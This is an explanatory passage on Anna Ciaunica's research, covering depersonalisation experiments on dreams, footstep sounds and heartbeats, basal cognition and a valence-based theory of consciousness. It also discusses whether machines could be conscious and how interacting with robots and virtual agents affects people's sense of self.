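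The Portuguese BIAL Foundation funded the main study of dreams. It had already supported Ciaunica's work with Harry Farmer on depersonalisation and the mirroring of other people in 2017–2018, according to MLAG's *Estranged from Oneself*. *Living in a dream*, the foundation's summary of the dream project, lists Ciaunica's fellow researchers as Jane Aspell of Anglia Ruskin University, Bigna Lenggenhager of the University of Konstanz, Jennifer Windt of Monash University and Matthew Gwyther. Gwyther, Lenggenhager and colleagues published the results in *Examining the association between depersonalisation traits and the bodily self* (2024). They recruited 514 adults between November 2021 and January 2022, excluding anyone who took antidepressants or antipsychotics, and asked them about their waking and dreaming experience in general.

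People with higher depersonalisation scores more often dreamed from an outside observer's viewpoint (r = 0.28) and had more nightmares (r = 0.33). Neither finding suggests dreams offer an escape. People with higher scores also reported more dreams with distinct sensations such as touch or pain (r = 0.23), which could mean the body becomes more present once reflection stops. But this link disappeared among the 223 people who scored 50 or more, the group closest to having the condition.

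Gwyther and colleagues call the results "mixed". They see some support for the idea that dreams continue waking experience, but also find them consistent with Ciaunica's idea that overthinking pauses during sleep. A theory that fits both outcomes is hard to test this way, and the questionnaire had no question about whether people felt closer to their former selves. In 2024, a study was under way in which participants answer questions about a particular dream as soon as they wake.

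The questions about waking life may be more informative. People with higher scores trusted their bodily signals much less (r = −0.52), but noticed them about as much as others did (r = −0.08). These answers do not support the prediction in *I overthink* of greater sensitivity to such signals. The result for trust may partly reflect overlapping questions, since one item on the trust scale is "I am at home in my body", which someone with depersonalisation would almost by definition deny.

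The dream study also weakens an argument in *Zoomed out*. Participants in *Zoomed out* had a mean depersonalisation score of 49.3, compared with 16.3 in an earlier sample of 300 people, and Ciaunica and her co-authors took this as indirect evidence that lockdown had increased depersonalisation. But the mean was even higher, at 54.8, in the dream study, which did not select people for their experience of lockdown. Online recruitment may therefore explain much of the difference between the first two scores. The dream study is an imperfect comparison, because some of its participants came from Ciaunica's earlier studies and may have had a particular interest in the subject.

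Ciaunica also co-leads a project on dreams in people diagnosed with depersonalisation. Its director is Helge Gillmeister, a psychologist at the University of Essex. The MIND Foundation does not give the project's funder or dates. Because it studies patients, the project comes closer to testing the prediction, but no results seem to be available yet. Gillmeister is also working, without Ciaunica, on a three-year project described in Wellcome's *RESTED*. It will look for causal links between sleep, heart rate and dissociation (the wider group of symptoms that includes depersonalisation) and test an intervention in young adults.

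### Footsteps and heartbeats

The prediction about footsteps relies on a device by Ana Tajadura-Jiménez of the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. Her "Magic Shoes" alter the sound of each step and play it back to the walker through headphones. *Bodily Sensory Inputs and Anomalous Bodily Experiences in Complex Regional Pain Syndrome*, a study of patients with chronic pain, gives typical settings. One version amplifies frequencies of 1–4 kHz by 12 decibels, to about four times their original amplitude, and reduces those of 83–250 Hz by the same amount. The other amplifies the low frequencies and reduces everything above 1 kHz. High-pitched steps suggest a light body and low-pitched steps a heavy one. According to *Auditory contributions to postural and locomotor control*, a 2026 review, such changes affect how heavy people feel and how they walk.

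Ciaunica led two projects with the shoes. The full title of "It's a Kind of Magic" refers to depersonalisation and psychedelic experiences, and CFCUL dates the project to 2022–2023. The Templeton World Charity Foundation and SSNAP, a programme in neuroscience and philosophy at Duke University, funded the project, according to *Moving with my Story* (Colombo, 2023), a master's thesis written within it. The plan included playing participants the footsteps of other people. Caparco, Galvez-Pol and colleagues presented the project at a conference in Brussels in March 2023 (*It's a Kind of Magic!*, 2023).

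The other project, *Walking with my Heart*, adds recordings of the heart. CFCUL lists Tajadura-Jiménez, the psychologist Lara Maister and the research assistant Simon Knogler as Ciaunica's team, but gives no funder or dates. A Francisco J. Varela award from Mind & Life Europe may have paid for it, since Alekseeva and Ciaunica acknowledge one, numbered 2021, in their paper on the same subject.

That paper extends the theory of attenuation to bodily rhythms. Heartbeats, breaths and steps are so regular that the brain can easily predict and ignore them. People are also less sensitive to sights and touches during systole, when the heart contracts and pumps out blood. If steps and heartbeats fall into a stable pattern, the whole moving body should be easier to ignore. Alekseeva and Ciaunica propose that overly precise signals disturb this pattern in depersonalisation, because the brain treats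 every small irregularity as new information.

The walking study compared 30 people who scored at least 50 on the Cambridge scale with 30 who scored 20 or less. They walked while hearing their footsteps unaltered, with the high frequencies raised, or with the low frequencies raised. According to the University of Lisbon abstract, altering the sounds did not change step rate, the interval between steps or acceleration in either group. The abstract lists bodily and emotional feelings among the measures but gives no results for them, although the prediction was mainly about feelings.

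The positive finding concerned timing. With unaltered sound, the low scorers' toes left the ground during systole more often than expected by chance, while the high scorers showed no such coupling. When the low frequencies were raised, the high scorers' steps did align with systole, both when the foot landed and when it left the ground. If reliable, this is the most encouraging result for treatment, because it suggests that sound can restore the coupling. *One Step Closer to my Heart*, a later abstract by Colombo, Knogler and colleagues, omits this result and reports only that the coupling is present in one group and absent in the other.

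Showing that the groups differ requires comparing them directly, and a significant result in only one group is not enough. With two groups, three kinds of sound and two moments in each step, there are also 12 possible comparisons with chance. If there were no coupling and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. The high scorers also walked faster, which could itself change how steps and heartbeats line up.

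Ayache, Ciaunica and Tajadura-Jiménez presented the study as a poster in Heraklion in July 2025, and no journal article seems to have followed. Alekseeva and Ciaunica write that they "expect to find" the difference in coupling, but attendees at the Lisbon workshop had heard the result in April 2024, more than a year before their paper appeared. The study therefore cannot count as independent confirmation of the theory.

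In a separate experiment, *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* (2024), Ciaunica, Ayache and colleagues measured the sense of agency, or feeling of control, both explicitly and indirectly. The indirect measure was intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Neither measure differed significantly between people with many depersonalisation experiences and people with few. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which failed attenuation weakens the feeling of control, though the participants were online volunteers rather than patients.

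A more direct test would measure attenuation itself. In a force-matching task, a device presses on a person's finger, and the person then tries to press on the same finger with equal force. People usually press too hard, because force they produce themselves feels weaker. If Ciaunica is right, people with depersonalisation should be more accurate than others. Alekseeva and Ciaunica describe a study in which experienced meditators did this task, and the same comparison with patients would be fairly simple to run. Roel Lesur and Tajadura-Jiménez (2026), in *Are Bodily Sounds Part of the Body?*, have designed a related test, which measures how far people attenuate sounds after hearing footsteps in or out of time with their own.

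## From living cells to artificial agents

Ciaunica argues that the self depends on how a body regulates itself, and that neurons carry out only part of this regulation. In *The brain is not mental!*, Ciaunica and colleagues argue that cognition also extends beyond the brain. Ciaunica wrote the draft, Levin commented on it, and Evgeniya Shmeleva contributed the section on the immune system.

### Cells that learn and remember

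The brain is made of cells, and neurons are one type among many. Ciaunica and her co-authors describe neurons as cells that evolution has optimised for speed, which lets an animal control its muscles quickly. Slower cells also exchange signals and adjust to their surroundings. Researchers use the term basal cognition for the learning, memory and problem-solving they attribute to cells and organisms without a brain.

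For example, bacteria in a biofilm (a colony that clings to a surface) signal to one another electrically, and changes in the voltage across their membranes can store a trace of past events. Much of the molecular machinery for this is probably older than neurons. About 30 per cent of the genes linked to the nervous system in planarian flatworms have counterparts in yeast and in a small flowering plant, neither of which has a nervous system.

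The immune system is the paper's main example. It responds faster and more strongly to a microbe it has met before. It also goes through a kind of training, in which developing cells that would attack the body's own tissues die before they mature. Immune and nerve cells regulate the body together. Under acute stress, hormones prompt some immune cells to move from the blood into the skin, where a wound is likely. During an infection, immune cells release signalling molecules that can cause loss of appetite, low mood and social withdrawal.

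How much these examples prove depends on what "cognition" means. Ciaunica and her co-authors define it minimally, as "information processing within a self-organizing system", meaning a system whose order arises from the interactions of its parts. Every living cell fits this definition, whatever experiments on biofilms show. They write that if cognition is information processing, "all bodily cells are cognitive in this minimal sense". Someone who reserves the word for reasoning and planning can accept all the biology and still hold that cognition happens only in brains.

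The examples matter more for the claim that cells without neurons literally learn and remember. Immune memory supports this claim only in part. Cells that recognise a microbe multiply, and some of their descendants survive for years, so much of the change is in the make-up of the population rather than in what a single cell has learned. The paper calls individual immune cells short-sighted and compares their joint response to the wisdom of a crowd. This is a better argument for cognition in networks of cells than in "every single cell of our bodies".

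Ciaunica and her co-authors also conclude that people "literally think with all the cells" they have. Immune signals affect how people think, but so does a failing kidney, and few would say that the kidney does some of the thinking. These findings also don't explain why any of the processing feels like something, a problem they explicitly set aside.

### From valence to a self

Ciaunica took up that problem in *Why is anything conscious?* (2024), written with Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, and Sean Welsh, who is also based in Australia. They begin with valence, meaning whether a state attracts or repels an organism. A single-celled organism moves towards glucose because natural selection has shaped it to do so, and it needs no concept of glucose or sweetness. They write that "death grounds meaning" because organisms with the wrong attractions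 die out.

A body with many cells has many attractions and repulsions at once. Hunger and thirst may be equally unpleasant overall but differ in their pattern of attractions and repulsions. On this account, felt qualities such as hunger or the look of red are such patterns, which an organism learns to tell apart because they help it predict what will be good or bad for it. Valence therefore comes before the organism sorts the world into objects and properties.

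Bennett, the corresponding author, supplied most of the mathematics, which describes how an organism learns what to do. A body can realise a finite number of basic conditions. A statement is any set of conditions that can hold together, and its extension E is the set of all statements that include it. If I stands for the situations an organism has met and O for the responses that kept it alive, a policy π is correct when

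E(I) ∩ E(π) = O

Several policies usually pass this test, and the theory favours the "weakest", the one with the largest extension:

w(π) = |E(π)|

Suppose there are four conditions: a fruit smells sweet, the day is damp, the animal eats, and the animal leaves. The animal cannot both eat and leave. It has met sweet fruit once, on a damp day, and eating was the correct response. "Eat" has a weakness of 4, "eat, sweet" and "eat, damp" have 2 each, and "eat, sweet, damp" has 1. All four policies fit the animal's experience, but "eat" assumes the least about the circumstances. One poisonous fruit would rule out "eat" and force the animal to discriminate. According to Bennett's proofs, a learner that always prefers the weakest correct policy needs the fewest examples.

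To predict what is good or bad for it, an organism must also identify causes. In the paper's example, Bob has seen Alice wear a raincoat whenever it rained and at no other time, so when he sees her wearing it, he can be certain it is raining. But forcing her to put it on doesn't make rain more likely. Bob can avoid inferring rain in that case only if he distinguishes what he causes from what he observes. Bennett and his co-authors call an organism's way of recognising its own interventions a first-order self. A fly needs one to tell whether it has moved or its surroundings have. Ciaunica's theory of depersonalisation relies on a similar ability, since the brain can turn down the sensations of a movement only if it identifies them as self-produced.

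A second-order self is a model of how one appears to somebody else. A raven that knows a rival is watching will pretend to hide food in one place and later move it to another. A third-order self adds a model of that model, so that a person can be aware of being aware. The April 2025 version of the paper arranges these abilities in stages:

| Stage | What it adds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (inert matter) | Rock |
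| 1 | Hard-wired responses | Single-celled protozoan |
| 2 | Learning | Nematode worm, box jellyfish |
| 3 | First-order self, phenomenal consciousness | Housefly |
| 4 | Second-order selves, access consciousness | Cat, dog, raven |
| 5 | Third-order selves | Human, perhaps Australian magpie |

Stages 2 and 3 are distinguished largely by navigation. Starving nematodes search at random, whereas bees and ants return to places where they found food before. This is good evidence of a difference in ability, but not in feeling. The 2025 version is also inconsistent about where feeling begins. In one passage, all living systems have some basic experience, but in another, there is nothing it is like to be an organism at stage 2. The second claim fits the rest of the argument better, and it implies that most of the cells in *The brain is not mental!* are cognitive but not conscious.

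This theory doesn't require an organism to have grown inside another one. Co-embodiment could explain how humans come to have a first-order self, but it isn't part of what such a self is.

### The argument against zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. The philosopher David Chalmers made it famous as a challenge to physicalism. If zombies are possible, no account of what people do can explain why they feel anything.

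Bennett and his co-authors reply with an argument about access consciousness, and in particular the ability to report. They follow the philosopher Paul Grice, for whom a speaker means something by intending the listener to recognise that intention. This requires a second-order self, which is a model of how the listener sees the speaker. The speaker also needs a first-order self to foresee how speaking will change the listener's view. They argue that the first-order self simply is what it is like to be the organism. Any being with human-level access consciousness would therefore have phenomenal consciousness too, and a human zombie could not exist. Experience without access would be common, since houseflies and many other animals would have it.

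Most of these steps concern abilities, which researchers can study. The conclusion depends on the last step, which identifies a first-order self with experience. Chalmers could agree that a zombie would track its own movements and model its listeners, and still ask why this should feel like anything. If that last step is correct, zombies are impossible, but someone who thinks they are possible has no reason to accept it.

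The view that pain is a pattern of repulsion that guides behaviour still has an advantage, because it explains why pain both feels bad and leads animals to avoid it. Someone who separates feeling from function has to explain why the two match so well.

### Software, bodies and conscious machines

The paper also criticises what Bennett calls computational dualism, which treats a mind as software that could run on any suitable hardware. A Python program does nothing until another program interprets it, that program depends on machine code, and the machine code triggers whatever the circuits are built to do. Software is thus a state of the hardware, not something separate from it. On this view, living bodies differ from computers because they adapt at every level, from cells to organs to the whole animal, while a computer running an AI system adapts only in its software. Bennett and his co-authors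 point out that large language models need far more data and energy than people do to learn to solve a problem. This comparison is about efficiency, and an inefficient system could still be conscious.

It is less clear whether the theory excludes conscious machines. According to the introduction, the body constitutes conscious experience and cannot be replaced by "a vat or an artificial system". The definitions are more permissive. They count any physical change of state as computation, and the 2025 version gives a computer as an example of a system they apply to. They do not mention cells or metabolism. Much of the formal work comes from Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How To Build Conscious Machines*. A robot could apparently meet every formal condition if it had to keep itself intact, adapted in its hardware as well as its software, and tracked its own actions. The formalism therefore counts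 against purely software minds, whatever machine they run on, but not against artificial minds in general.

A functionalist, who holds that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, could press this further. Bennett and his co-authors define a first-order self by what it does. Engineers already build robots that subtract the effects of their own movement from their camera images, so by that definition these robots should have one. One reply is that a robot has no valence of its own because its designers chose its goals, but the fly did not choose its goals either, since natural selection fixed them. A better reply is that a fly that fails dies, whereas a simulated fly that "dies" leaves the computer running as before. That difference is real, but the functionalist would still ask why experience should depend on it.

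Ciaunica's co-authors on other papers have joined the same debate. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* explores a biological alternative to functionalism. Seth and Rosas also worked with researchers at Google DeepMind to write a framework for assessing AI systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels at which consciousness might depend on a system's organisation: its behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its relation to its environment. The theory in *Why is anything conscious?* would belong mainly to the last two.

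The framework combines the levels as a weighted average:

P = Σ w(i) × P(i)

where w(i) is the credence that level i is the one that matters, and P(i) is the probability that the system is conscious if it does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a language model scores 0.8 at the computational level and 0.01 at the organismic one. Someone who puts 90 per cent of their credence on computation and the rest on the organism arrives at 0.72. With the weights reversed, the result is 0.09. Chandaria and colleagues obtain values for current language models from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, and warn that this range shows sensitivity to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. Anyone persuaded by Ciaunica's view of the body would end up near the bottom of it.

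They also cite a 2026 paper by Bekkers and Ciaunica on the harms of misjudging whether a system is conscious. Their own examples include diverting resources from people to machines that feel nothing, and allowing conscious machines to suffer on a large scale.

In the 2026 version of *Why is anything conscious?*, Bennett and colleagues show that an evaluator can miss a mind by considering only the wrong kinds of mind. An evaluator who starts with a 50 per cent probability that a system has a mind will lower it to about 1 per cent if every mind-like hypothesis considered fits the system's behaviour 100 times worse than random noise does. But the system may have a kind of mind the evaluator left out, whether it is an unfamiliar animal or an unfamiliar machine.

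### How machines affect the human sense of self

In her experiments with artificial agents, Ciaunica studies the people who interact with them. The main project was INTERSELF, short for "The Interacting Self". According to the Interacting Minds Centre's *The Interacting Self*, Portugal's national science foundation awarded Ciaunica €250,000 for three years, and the centre, at Aarhus University in Denmark, was a partner. The psychologist Antonia Hamilton co-led the project, and INTERSELF's *Team* also lists Friston and Gallagher. The grant also supported the work on *Why is anything conscious?*

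The project investigated how social contact with robots, virtual characters and chatbots affects people's sense of self. CFCUL's *O Self Interactivo* adds the broader hope that making and understanding "Artificial Others" will teach people about the human self. Depersonalisation is a natural test case because people who have it often say they feel like a robot.

Jesper Rørvig, who spoke at an INTERSELF workshop in March 2023, studied this in a master's thesis, *Embodied Joint Agency in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024). The first study found that people with more depersonalisation traits had more negative attitudes towards robots. In the second, participants did a joint task in person with a humanoid robot and with another person. They felt more depersonalised after working with the robot than before, and the trend was the opposite after working with a person. This is the most direct evidence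 so far that contact with a machine can affect the sense of self. However, someone who has just worked beside a robot may find "I feel like a robot" an apt description without feeling any more detached. Comparing the robot with an equally unfamiliar machine that does not look human would help to separate these explanations.

A later experiment put 43 people in virtual reality, where each had the body of either a human or a robot and worked beside a human or robot partner. *(Dis)Embodied Joint Agency in Human-Virtual Agents Interactions* reports the results, and Ciaunica presented closely related work in Barcelona in May 2026. The participants did the joint Simon task, in which two people each respond to one of two signals. People tend to respond more slowly when their signal appears on their partner's side, although its position is irrelevant. Psychologists often take this delay as a sign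 that they are keeping track of the partner's part in the task. The size of the effect is

J = RT(partner's side) − RT(own side)

where RT is the reaction time.

People with many depersonalisation experiences reacted faster with a human body than with a robot one. But J is the difference between two reaction times, so it can stay the same when both times get shorter. If someone took 400 and 420 milliseconds with a human body, and 430 and 450 with a robot one, J would be 20 milliseconds in both cases. The faster reactions alone therefore don't show a stronger sense of acting together.

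On a test of intentional binding, the same group judged the interval between action and effect to be shorter when they had a robot body, which would suggest more control. But they were quicker as humans, so it is hard to say which body suited them better. The online study by Ciaunica and colleagues, which found no significant difference in binding, did not vary the participant's body. The virtual-reality result may mean that the body matters, but it needs repeating because the study had only 43 participants.

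In 2025–2026 Ciaunica continued this research as a fellow of the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS). With the social neuroscientist Ruud Hortensius, she leads a group on "hybrid agencies", which include systems that combine living cells with synthetic materials. The group asks whether one needs a body to be "somebody", and what different disciplines mean by an agent. It held a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in February 2026. NIAS's *Hybrid Agencies* describes her as a principal investigator in an artificial intelligence group at INESC-ID, where her laboratory is based. Her own project compares pairs of people with pairs of one person and one artificial agent. Her fellowship profile lists much the same methods as those of her Lisbon laboratory. The project has not yet reported results.

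Ciaunica's public statements on AI from this period concern its effects on users. She writes that people spontaneously attribute intentions to artificial agents, and that researchers know little about what this does to the sense of self. In the abstract of her Barcelona talk, she calls for "more human-body centred design", especially for artificial agents that people deal with every day. She does not take a position on AI regulation or the dangers of more capable systems in either statement. Levin, who advises the NIAS group, has a different emphasis. According to NIAS's *Michael Levin*, the group will develop tools to recognise, communicate with and "ethically relate to a wide range of novel beings".
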